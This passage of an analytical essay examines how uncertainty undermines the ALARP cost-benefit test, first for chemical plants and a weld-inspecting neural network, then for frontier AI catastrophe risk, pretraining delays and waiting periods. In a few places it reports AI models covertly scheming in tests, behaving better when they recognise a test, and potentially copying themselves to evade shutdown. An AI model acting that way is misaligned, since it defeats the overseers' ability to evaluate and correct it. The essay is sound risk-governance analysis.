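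Lauridsen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to analysts' choices rather than gaps in scientific knowledge. Some teams took different failure rates from the same database. An earlier European exercise on system reliability found that each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams. An operator who asks one consultant for an estimate and a margin of error may therefore get a misleadingly narrow range.

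### The median and the mean

Suppose the true risk at the example plant could be anywhere from a tenth of the estimate to ten times it. The system still costs £400,000 and halves the risk. At the low end of that range, it prevents £10,000 worth of harm and the disproportion ratio is 40, while at the high end it prevents £1 million worth and the ratio is 0.4.

This range, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, covers the whole of HSE's middle band for the public. HSE wants F to rise with the risk, so an error in the risk estimate changes both the ratio and the F it is compared with. On the logarithmic scale that gave an F of 5.5, the operator has to install the system if the estimate is right. If the true risk is just over a fifth lower, the ratio rises to about 5, F falls to about 5, and the operator may refuse.

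Now hold F at 3 and let the multiplier, the true risk divided by the estimate, be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The true risk is then as likely to lie between a tenth of the estimate and the estimate as between the estimate and ten times it. The median multiplier is 1, so the ratio is 4 and the operator may refuse. The mean is higher, because the large multipliers raise the average more than the small ones lower it. If the risk could be wrong by a factor of k in either direction, the mean multiplier is:

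(k − 1/k) / (2 ln k)

For a factor of 10, the mean is 9.9 / 4.61, or about 2.15, times the median. The expected benefit is then £215,000 and the ratio of cost to benefit is about 1.9, so at an F of 3 the operator must install the system. Under the median estimate, the operator would not have to install it.

The mean can be justified by imagining 1,000 operators who each face the same uncertainty, with their true risks spread over the range in this way. Installing the system everywhere would cost £400 million and prevent about £215 million worth of harm. An analyst should divide the cost by the average benefit, rather than average the cost-benefit ratios of the individual plants. Averaging the ratios would give 8.6, which is too high because it gives too much weight to plants where the system does almost nothing.

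| Possible error in either direction | Range of the ratio | Ratio using the median | Ratio using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.3 to 12 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.4 to 40 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Factor of 100 | 0.04 to 400 | 4 | 0.4 |

An operator who uses the mean therefore has to spend more when it knows less, even if its central estimate stays the same. This gives the operator a reason to overstate the estimate's precision. With an F of 3, it could avoid installing the system by claiming that the estimate is off by at most a factor of 3.

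The mean also depends on how the analyst spreads probability over the range. If every multiplier between 0.1 and 10 were equally likely on a linear scale, the mean would be 5.05 and the ratio 0.8, so the operator would have to install the system even under a plain balance of costs and benefits. Two analysts could agree on the range and still disagree about whether the operator must install the system, and there would be few accidents to show which of them was right.

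### When the test gives one answer

Uncertainty does not always matter. Let L be the lowest credible number of deaths a measure would prevent and U the highest. The test gives a definite answer in two situations:

The operator must install the measure if C ≤ F × VPF × L

The operator may refuse the measure if C > F × VPF × U

The test gives a definite answer only if the whole credible range of the ratio lies on one side of F. At the example plant, L is 0.005 and U is 0.5. With an F of 3, the operator would have to install a system costing up to £30,000 and could refuse one costing more than £3 million. Between those prices, the answer depends on which part of the range the analyst believes.

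The condition also lets us compare uncertainty about F with uncertainty about the risk. If the risk were known exactly but F could be anywhere from 2 to 10, only prices between £200,000 and £1 million would be in dispute, a fivefold range. If everyone agreed that F was 3 but the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 either way, the disputed prices would span a hundredfold range. With both kinds of uncertainty, they would run from £20,000 to £10 million. For rare accidents, then, setting a single value for F might remove only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

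ALARP does not specify whether to use the median, the mean or a more cautious estimate of an uncertain risk, and knowing more about pipes would not settle that choice. A defender of ALARP could attribute the uncertainty to missing facts rather than to the rule, but while that is true of uncertainty about a pipe's length, it is not true of uncertainty about which estimate to use.

The burden of proof does not settle the question either, because two readings of the law seem possible. An operator facing prosecution has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. With an F of 3, there is a 56% chance that the true ratio is above 3, so the operator could argue that the cost was more likely than not grossly disproportionate. The prosecution could answer that "risk" already means an average over what might happen, so the court should use the ratio of 1.9.

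### Ways to deal with the range

The example plant's operator could respond to the uncertainty in at least five ways. The table keeps the basic F at 3 and still assumes that the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction.

| Response | Result | Must the operator install the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | Ratio of 1.9 | Yes |
| Keep the central estimate but double F for uncertainty | Ratio of 4 against an F of 6 | Yes |
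| Use a risk that has only a 5% chance of being too low | Ratio of 0.5 | Yes |
| Consider a set of probabilities | Ratios from 0.4 to 40 | No single answer |
| Get more information first | A perfect study would be worth up to about £145,000 | Not yet |

Langdalen acknowledges that portfolio theory makes it rational to use expected values. A company with many independent projects will overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and the errors will tend to balance unless every consultant uses the same mistaken failure rate. At the example plant, about half the expected benefit comes from the 15% chance that the risk is more than five times the estimate, so anyone who doubts that part of the range has reason to doubt the result.

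Raising F is easy, and HSE already lists imprecise estimates as one reason for a high factor. To match the mean exactly, the operator would multiply F by 2.15. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, the multiplier would be about 11 and would raise an F of 3 to 33, far above the 10 that HSE treats as a likely maximum. A single F for every hazard therefore can't correctly allow for uncertainty.

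Using a cautious estimate protects residents but can lead a company to spend money in the wrong place. Suppose the company could instead spend its £400,000 on a well-understood hazard at another site and prevent 0.2 deaths. The mean benefit at the example plant is about 0.11 deaths prevented, but the cautious estimate is 0.4. If the company could afford only one measure and compared 0.4 with 0.2, it would choose the plant and prevent about half as many deaths on average as it would at the other site.

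Using a set of probabilities means keeping every distribution that the evidence allows instead of choosing one. This suits deep uncertainty, when analysts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. The method shows the disagreement, but the operator still has to decide which measures to install. The operator could install every measure that passes under at least one distribution, which is close to using a cautious estimate, or only those that pass under all of them, which favours the operator. The word "gross" supports the first rule better than the second, though no court has had to choose between them.

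Sometimes the best use of money is to get more information. If a perfect study found that the risk was low, the company could avoid spending £400,000 on a system it did not need. With deaths valued at three times the VPF, this possibility makes the study worth about £145,000 on average. No real study could reveal the true risk of a rare explosion, so a real one would be worth less. Finding out a pipe's length, however, costs almost nothing. The study itself does not reduce the risk, and residents live with the full risk until it is finished.

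### The strength of knowledge

Two plants with the same expected number of deaths count as equally risky in an expected-value calculation, even if one estimate comes from decades of records at hundreds of similar sites and the other from a computer model that nobody has checked against a real accident.

Aven considers it a myth that risk equals expected value. In Aven's view, risk consists of the possible consequences and the uncertainty about them. In *Use of decision criteria based on expected values to support decision-making*, Aven and Flage (2009) ask whether metrics such as expected cost per expected life saved take enough account of uncertainty, though they accept that such metrics are practical. Abrahamsen, Aven and Røed (2009) argue in *A new visualizing tool for communicating cost-effectiveness of safety measures* that cost-effectiveness analysis does not take enough account of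 uncertainty. They propose a diagram that shows the uncertainty beside the expected value, to help choose which safety measures to examine more closely.

Langdalen's thesis describes what analysts could report about the knowledge behind a risk estimate. One of its papers suggests a way to search for hidden assumptions. Another is about plugging abandoned offshore wells, where companies use risk estimates to justify designs cheaper than those the standard rules require. In that paper, Langdalen and colleagues propose that analysts assess how likely each important assumption is to be wrong and report that along with the risk of a leak. If all the teams in the ASSURANCE exercise had done this, they might have noticed sooner that they were using different pipe lengths.

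An economist can reply that expected values already account for weak knowledge. At the example plant, a wider range raises the mean, and with it the benefit of the system. Once the analyst includes this uncertainty, two measures with the same expected benefit would save the same number of lives on average. Spending more on the less certain one would leave less money for saving lives elsewhere.

The reply is strong if analysts choose their distributions honestly and carefully, but weaker if the operator pays for the analysis. Where knowledge is poor, the operator can choose among several defensible assumptions and report those that excuse it from reducing the risk further. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask how strong the knowledge behind an estimate is, even if it accepts expected values in principle.

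Some of Aven's colleagues would vary the weight given to cost-benefit analysis from one decision to the next. In their note on the layered approach to ALARP, Abrahamsen and colleagues found that the weight given to uncertainty depends on how the user interprets the procedure. *Using the ALARP principle for safety management in the energy production sector* (Abrahamsen, Abrahamsen and colleagues, 2018) recommends a "dynamic interpretation", in which decisions would range from one extreme based on expected values to another based on the precautionary principle. The right position would depend on circumstances such as how well engineers understand the chemistry, whether the company uses the best available technology, and how large the losses could be.

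These circumstances are relevant, but nothing specifies how much weight each should get, which is also true of the six considerations in Fingleton's Recommendation 8. At the example plant, a decision maker who relied only on expected values would refuse the system because its £400,000 cost exceeds its benefits of about £215,000. A decision maker at the other extreme might ignore cost. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that Aven's version of the principle calls for caution when the consequences could be serious and the science is uncertain, and doesn't limit that caution to cost-effective measures. An explosion that could kill 400 people clearly meets the condition of serious consequences.

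Langdalen supports a flexible approach but warns that too much caution can waste limited safety budgets and discourage innovation. Miller, by contrast, would abandon predicted frequencies altogether. According to Miller, most of the data on chemical plants come from small leaks, which have different causes from the large leaks that lead to major accidents. Miller also cites two murder trials in which expert witnesses gave probabilities that were wrong by nine and ten orders of magnitude, and the errors were not discovered for years.

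The trials show that experts can miss enormous errors, but the trials did not involve engineering data. The ASSURANCE results only partly support Miller's view. Some estimates were little better than guesses, but others differed by no more than a factor of 6 once the teams shared basic facts.

### Counting caution twice

An analyst who raises both the risk estimate and F because the estimate is uncertain counts the same uncertainty twice. At the example plant, taking the top of the range gives £1 million of benefits, and applying an F of 10 would require the operator to spend up to £10 million. Since the mean number of deaths prevented is about 0.11, the operator would be spending up to about £93 million per death prevented.

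The double counting can be hard to detect. Lauridsen and colleagues list the analyst's general level of caution as a separate source of disagreement. A consultant may assume that a tank is full, that the wind blows towards the houses and that staff respond slowly. The operator may then report the result as a best estimate, and an inspector who applies a high F cannot tell how much caution the estimate already includes.

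Raising both the risk estimate and F can be justified if F exists for a reason other than uncertainty, such as the economic grounds that Jones-Lee and Aven examined, because the two increases then address different concerns. But HSE gives more than one reason for a high factor, so an analyst cannot tell how much of F is already an allowance for uncertainty. The safest course is to use an estimate without hidden margins, state the range separately, and allow for uncertainty only once.

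### A test for machine-learning models

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* applies similar methods to complex computer models, including neural networks. Di Francesco and colleagues begin with a warning from banking, where a review of the 2008 financial crisis found that mathematical sophistication had given "false assurance". They define model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong or misused outputs. To calculate it, an analyst lists the situations in which the model will work and the outputs it might give. The risk is:

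Sum of (chance of the situation × chance of the output in that situation × cost of the result)

The analyst does the same for the alternatives, including existing practice, and prefers the option with the lowest total. Model risk arises only when someone uses a model's output, so the analyst first has to identify which decisions depend on the model.

The paper's example is a neural network used to detect defects in X-ray images of welds. A human inspector costs £350 per image. The network costs almost nothing to run, but it sometimes misses a defect or causes an unnecessary repair. In a third, hybrid option, an inspector checks an image only when the network reports one of the two more serious defects, a crack or a weld that does not go all the way through.

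| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Incomplete penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The costs include repairs and the expected cost of failures. The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector is cheapest for defective ones, so the choice depends on how common defects are. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

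This method has no disproportion factor, and adding one could reverse the result. If 90% of welds are sound, the hybrid's total expected cost is about £110 less per image than the inspector's, even though its expected failures cost roughly £180 more. Using the inspector would cost about £290 more in inspection and repairs to prevent £180 of harm, a ratio of about 1.6. If all of that harm fell on other people, the company would have to keep the inspector for any disproportion factor F above about 1.6.

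Di Francesco and colleagues use the value of information to decide how much to test the network. For 100 images of welds with incomplete penetration, further testing would be worth at most £5,107. For sound welds, they do not expect more testing to change the best choice, so it would be worth nothing. They conclude that a company should test where the results could change its decision, which may not be where uncertainty is highest. They treat model risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than its benefits, which again amounts to an F of 1.

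The calculation assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which the paper calls unrealistic but uses as the hardest standard for the network to meet. It also assumes that about three-quarters of failures cost around £50,000 and that the rest average £240,000. The company has to supply the proportion of welds with each defect, and the test images have to resemble the ones the network will process in use. Di Francesco and colleagues recommend monitoring because conditions can change.

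The method accounts for uncertainty about the network's error rate, but the result can depend heavily on the assumptions made before the test results are considered. The network correctly identified all 60 test images of incomplete penetration. The analysis, however, starts by treating every set of error rates as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding four imaginary images, one of which the network wrongly passes as sound. The estimated chance of missing the defect is therefore 1 in 64. At an average failure cost of £97,500, that adds about £1,500 to the expected cost per image, which is more than the whole difference between the network and the inspector.

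If each imaginary image counted for only a tenth as much, the network alone would cost about £3,160 per image of this defect, less than the inspector. Both starting assumptions are defensible, and a few hundred more test images would make the choice between them matter much less. A company cannot collect test data on a failure that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, so its starting assumption would largely determine the estimated risk.

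## Whether disagreement about AI catastrophe makes the test undecidable

The seven teams at the ammonia store could look up failure rates for pipes and tanks, even if they picked different rates. Nobody has failure rates for AI catastrophe, and forecasters who have debated the question together give probabilities that differ by a factor of about 170. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed applying ALARP to AI developers, partly because the worst outcomes would be so severe.

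### Proposals for AI developers

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard. They cited medical device regulation, where the Commission had insisted on the same phrase and ruled out economic considerations. Some consultants responded by telling manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document.

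Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". They thought it suited AI's "fat tail" of unlikely but very grave risks, since the disproportion can rise with the risk. But most engineers' scales base the disproportion factor, F, on the risk to one person, so these scales could assign some of the lowest factors to the gravest AI risks. Goose's scale would avoid this because it bases F on the number of people killed.

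EU legislators chose the Parliament's phrase for the final Act in 2024. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply ALARP to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They observe that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem because a developer may release the model once further reductions in risk would be grossly disproportionate.

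In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe ALARP as a rule for the band between two risk thresholds, as in HSE's scheme, and note complaints that it is vague and stifles innovation. They mainly propose that companies define how much risk is too much, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds, the abilities that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a company might decide how well a model can explain how to make a biological weapon before it needs stronger safeguards. Evaluators can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risks, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

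Copying a threshold from another industry would not settle what level of AI risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Later work has made some progress towards risk thresholds. AIGI (2025), an AI governance research group at Oxford, discussed tiers based on a system's expected harm, each with its own safeguards. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that frontier developers still relied mostly on capability thresholds, whereas established standards offer methods such as ALARP for deciding what risk is tolerable.

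The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each company that signs it to write a safety framework containing "a description and justification of the systemic risk acceptance criteria". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk they find acceptable but must set measurable risk tiers in advance. This stops a company from relaxing its limit when a finished model turns out to exceed it, but two companies can still choose different limits. The same objection applies to letting Norwegian oil companies set their own.

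Enforcement has changed since the code appeared. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. These powers let the Commission question a company's criteria, but they do not set a common figure.

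### How far apart the estimates are

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, ran a tournament for 169 people, about half of them "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The paper defines "existential catastrophe" as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

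| Study | Question | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Will AI cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Karger and colleagues | Will AI kill over 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100? | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| Karger and colleagues | Will AI cause extinction by 2100? | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% |
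| Rosenberg and colleagues | Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | Concerned group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |

These answers date from 2022 and 2023, and the same people might answer differently after the advances since then. A more recent figure for one developer is second-hand. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person recalls that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%. Another guesses that Amodei would say less than 1% if Anthropic were the first to build superintelligence.

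In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating the probability of catastrophe as fixed, arguing that it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that good choices can make it "very small". This matters for ALARP because the test requires an estimate of the risk before a particular safeguard is added. Two forecasters may give different estimates because one expects developers to add that safeguard anyway.

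Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad views, of AI as a controllable tool and of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This resembles the ammonia store, where the teams' estimates moved closer together once they had agreed on the length of a pipe.

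But familiarity does not fully explain the disagreement. The participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study read and debated each other's arguments, and neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best they found was independent testers showing that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, which would close only about 5% of the gap on average, so a regulator who waited for the groups to agree could wait a long time.

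Whether ALARP applies at all depends on which estimate is used. If the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' figure would give each person about a 1 in 64,000 chance of dying each year, which is inside HSE's tolerable band for the public. The concerned group's figure would give about 1 in 400, which HSE would rule out regardless of the benefits. HSE's limit for large accidents would rule out both, because extending it in proportion to 8 billion deaths gives a maximum yearly frequency of 1 in 800 billion, though HSE never meant the limit to apply to the end of humanity.

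### The break-even probability

Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that costs C. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without it, r the share of that probability the safeguard removes, and L the money value of the loss. The expected harm prevented is p × r × L, so the developer must adopt the safeguard unless C is more than F × p × r × L. The break-even probability, at which the safeguard just becomes required, is:

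p* = C / (F × r × L)

Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and removes 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. At £2 million per death, L is £2 trillion. With an F of 1, p* is £1 billion / (0.01 × £2 trillion), or 5%. With an F of 10, it is 0.5%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, L is £16,000 trillion and, with an F of 10, p* falls to about 6 in 10 million.

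| Deaths | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability at F = 1 | Break-even probability at F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | Above 100%, so never required | 50% |
| 8 billion | 1% | 6 in 1 million | 6 in 10 million |
| 8 billion | 0.01% | 6 in 10,000 | 6 in 100,000 |

Changing F from 1 to 10 moves the break-even probability by a factor of 10. Changing r from 1% to 0.01% moves it by a factor of 100, and changing the number of deaths from a million to 8 billion moves it by a factor of 8,000.

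F still matters for the smaller catastrophe. A developer who put its probability at 2% could refuse the £1 billion safeguard if F were 1 but not if it were 10. For extinction, disagreement over p can stop mattering too. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is nearly 200 times the break-even probability when F is 1, so both groups of forecasters would have to require the safeguard if it really removed 1% of the risk.

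This overstates p for a single developer, because the forecasters were estimating the risk from all AI up to 2100, and a developer is responsible only for the risk from its own models. If one company accounted for a thousandth of the sceptics' figure, p would be about 1 in a million. That lies between the break-even probabilities for an F of 1 and an F of 10, so the result would again depend on F.

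Dividing responsibility between developers is difficult. Where a danger already exists, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system adds to the risk, but they find it unclear whether the baseline should include other AI systems. If it includes the systems a company expects its competitors to build, each company could justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

A very large L raises a more basic problem, because the standard VPF is meant for small cuts in risk. Multiplying it by 8 billion gives more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year, which nobody could pay. With an F of 10 and a probability of 20%, a developer would have to spend up to £320 trillion under the formula to remove 1% of the risk. An analyst could use a lower VPF for poorer countries, but also counting the people who would never be born would raise L, and there is no agreed limit on how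 many to count.

ALARP therefore does not ease the problem of infinite severity in the way Feakins and colleagues hope. If L is infinite, p* is zero, and no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to any reduction in risk. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard that helped at all, and stop development if that helped more. Under ALARP, the developer may stop adding safeguards only after somebody has put a finite value on the loss or decided not to weigh it in money. A regulator could take the second course and rely on qualitative judgement, but then that judgement, rather than ALARP, would ease the problem.

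### A six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the model's alignment, so that it behaves as its developers intend. No safety incident had prompted the decision.

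The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 to 3 days later because other research continues. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

To apply ALARP, an analyst has to turn those days into a reduction in risk. In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Suppose that a year's delay would halve the risk and that shorter delays work in proportion. Two and a half days would then remove about 0.34% of it. If the delay cost Anthropic £1 billion, and the forecasters' figures applied to this decision, the results would be:

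| Probability of catastrophe | Deaths | Value of the harm prevented | Disproportion ratio | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1 million | £8 million | 122 | No |
| 20% | 1 million | £1.4 billion | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.12% | 8 billion | £66 billion | 0.02 | Yes |
| 20% | 8 billion | £11 trillion | 0.0001 | Yes |

These answers depend on whether the analyst counts extinction as possible and, if not, on whose probability estimate the analyst accepts. No value of F between 1 and 10 would change any of them.

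The table leaves out the benefits of the work done during the delay. If better security and alignment removed another 1% of the risk, they would be worth about three times as much as the postponement. Anthropic might have done some of that work without delaying pretraining, so the result of the test could depend on whether an analyst assesses the delay alone or together with the work.

The table also leaves out the good that AI might do, such as the faster medical progress Amodei hopes for. If a year's delay led to a million deaths that AI would have prevented, two and a half days would lead to about 6,800, valued at £14 billion. That is ten times the harm prevented in the second row, so the delay would do more harm than good. It is about a fifth of the harm prevented in the third row, so there the delay would still pass. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company's revenue is a poor measure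 of such benefits, because a fundamental scientific advance may earn its discoverer very little.

People also disagree about whether delay raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrates the danger by supposing that a careful developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and any other developer has a 60% chance. On those figures, the risk is 20% if the careful developer leads and 40% if it does not. A delay of two and a half days would cut the 20% risk by about 0.07 percentage points. That gain would be cancelled if the delay also made the careful developer 0.34 percentage points more likely to lose its lead.

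Nobody can measure such a small change in the odds of winning a race. Yet HSE tells duty holders not to introduce a measure that creates more risk than it prevents. With 8 billion lives at stake, ALARP could require the delay or forbid it, depending on whether the delay prevents more risk than it creates.

Another commenter asks whether the pause is real, or whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. In the second case, the company lost almost nothing by the delay, so the delay would pass the test more easily but would be poor evidence of what Anthropic was willing to give up for safety.

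### What an analyst can still decide

The test still requires cheap safeguards despite all this disagreement, provided that they do not make anything worse. If p ranges from 0.12% to 20%, r from 0.01% to 1%, and the deaths from a million to 8 billion, a safeguard prevents £240,000 worth of harm even at the lowest values. A developer would therefore have to pay £200,000 for a check on who can copy its model's weights, even with an F of 1 and the sceptics' figures.

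With every estimate at the top of its range and F at 10, the developer could refuse a safeguard only if it cost more than £320 trillion. By the condition set out in the ammonia store discussion, the test gives no definite answer for safeguards priced between the lower figure and this one. Fixing F at 1 would reduce the upper figure to £32 trillion, which is still too high to help any developer.

If people agree that extinction is possible, they have much less left to dispute. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, with an F of 1, a £1 billion safeguard passes the test if it removes about 1/19,000 of the risk. The remaining disagreement is almost entirely about r, the fraction of the risk that the safeguard removes, which no developer can measure on real catastrophes.

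Tests can measure behaviour that might lead to a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests, a reduction of more than 90%. The share of catastrophe risk removed could be much smaller if the remaining cases are the dangerous ones, or if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

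Comparing two safeguards against the same catastrophe is easier because p and L are the same for both and cancel out, as does F. The comparison then depends only on what each safeguard costs and the share of the risk it removes.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build better ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that, in a separate run of the same group's model, a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

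These milestones differ from the "dangerous capabilities" in the pretraining result, but for all of them the waiting period seems to produce several times as much delay. If the pretraining delay costs £1 billion for two and a half days, that is £400 million a day. Using the two-week figure, the 14-day wait would be better value at anything under about £5.6 billion. People who think extinction very unlikely and people who think it probable can both accept that ranking, but only if they trust the AI Futures Project's model and set aside the security and alignment work that was the stated reason for the pretraining delay.

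Ranking two safeguards does not establish whether the better one is enough or whether even both would be too little. ALARP also gives no stable answer to whether a company should train the next model at all. On the sceptics' figure for extinction, and with an F of 1, a developer worth £1 trillion would have to shut down if its closure removed just over 5% of the total risk. But closure might remove none of the risk if competitors took its place.

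The burden of proof would settle these cases in a sense, because doubt would count against the developer. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A strict regulator would then block every such model, whatever its actual risk. In practice, Westover instead expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to approve weak arguments.

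Westover, another AI Futures Project writer, would use fixed rules for now, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Anyone could check whether a company had obeyed without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The rule has the same weakness as the Dutch risk limit, because someone has to choose the six-month threshold, and it would apply regardless of how much it achieved.

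### Good practice written by the developers

Operators of British chemical works can usually follow relevant good practice instead of doing these calculations. Frontier AI developers have much less good practice to follow. Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of settled standards one of the biggest obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI, because engineers in other fields derive detailed requirements from such standards. Car makers, for instance, follow an international standard that assigns safety levels to components. The nearest equivalents in AI are safety levels that individual developers have written for themselves.

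The EU code tells companies to keep their safety frameworks "state-of-the-art". This helps if one company has a better safeguard, because the others then have something to match. But the leading companies largely create the state of the art they must follow. Fraser and Bello y Villarino foresaw this difficulty in 2023, when Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted. They thought Google's motive was purely commercial, to keep up with OpenAI. If all the leading developers loosened their practices for that reason, a company could match the state of the art and still be less safe than before.

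Amodei describes competition working the other way, in a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to mention this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well spread good ideas, but a practice can attract recruits without being the most effective use of money, and a developer may have less reason to publicise a safeguard that would slow its own products.

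Developers can also define their limits in ways that let the total risk grow. One developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On that approach, a dangerous ability may count for less once a competitor's model has it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" effect when companies measure each model against a shifting baseline. If ten successive models each raised the existing risk by 10%, every company could call its own contribution small, but the risk would grow to about 2.6 times its original level.

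Regulators could turn some company practices into genuine precedents. HSE accepts a control as good practice on its own judgement, and the AI Office now has the powers to do something similar. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. However, Westover doubts that anyone can yet write a good standard for safety cases, and fears that regulators would treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

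People who disagree about AI catastrophe can agree most easily on procedures. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Lifland supports all three, despite disagreeing with Amodei about whether to pause AI development altogether. Amodei also notes that an accord published by the White House advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedding evaluators. A regulator could reasonably treat these procedures as good practice already, whatever probability it assigns to catastrophe.

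There is no such agreement on how long the waiting period should be. Anthropic is trying 14 days, Amodei recommends starting with 60 to 90, Lifland would prefer longer, and Westover suggests six months. If other companies copied Anthropic, 14 days could become the industry norm before anyone had shown that a longer wait would be grossly disproportionate. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a company had waited 14 days, but would have no agreed standard for judging whether it should have waited 60.
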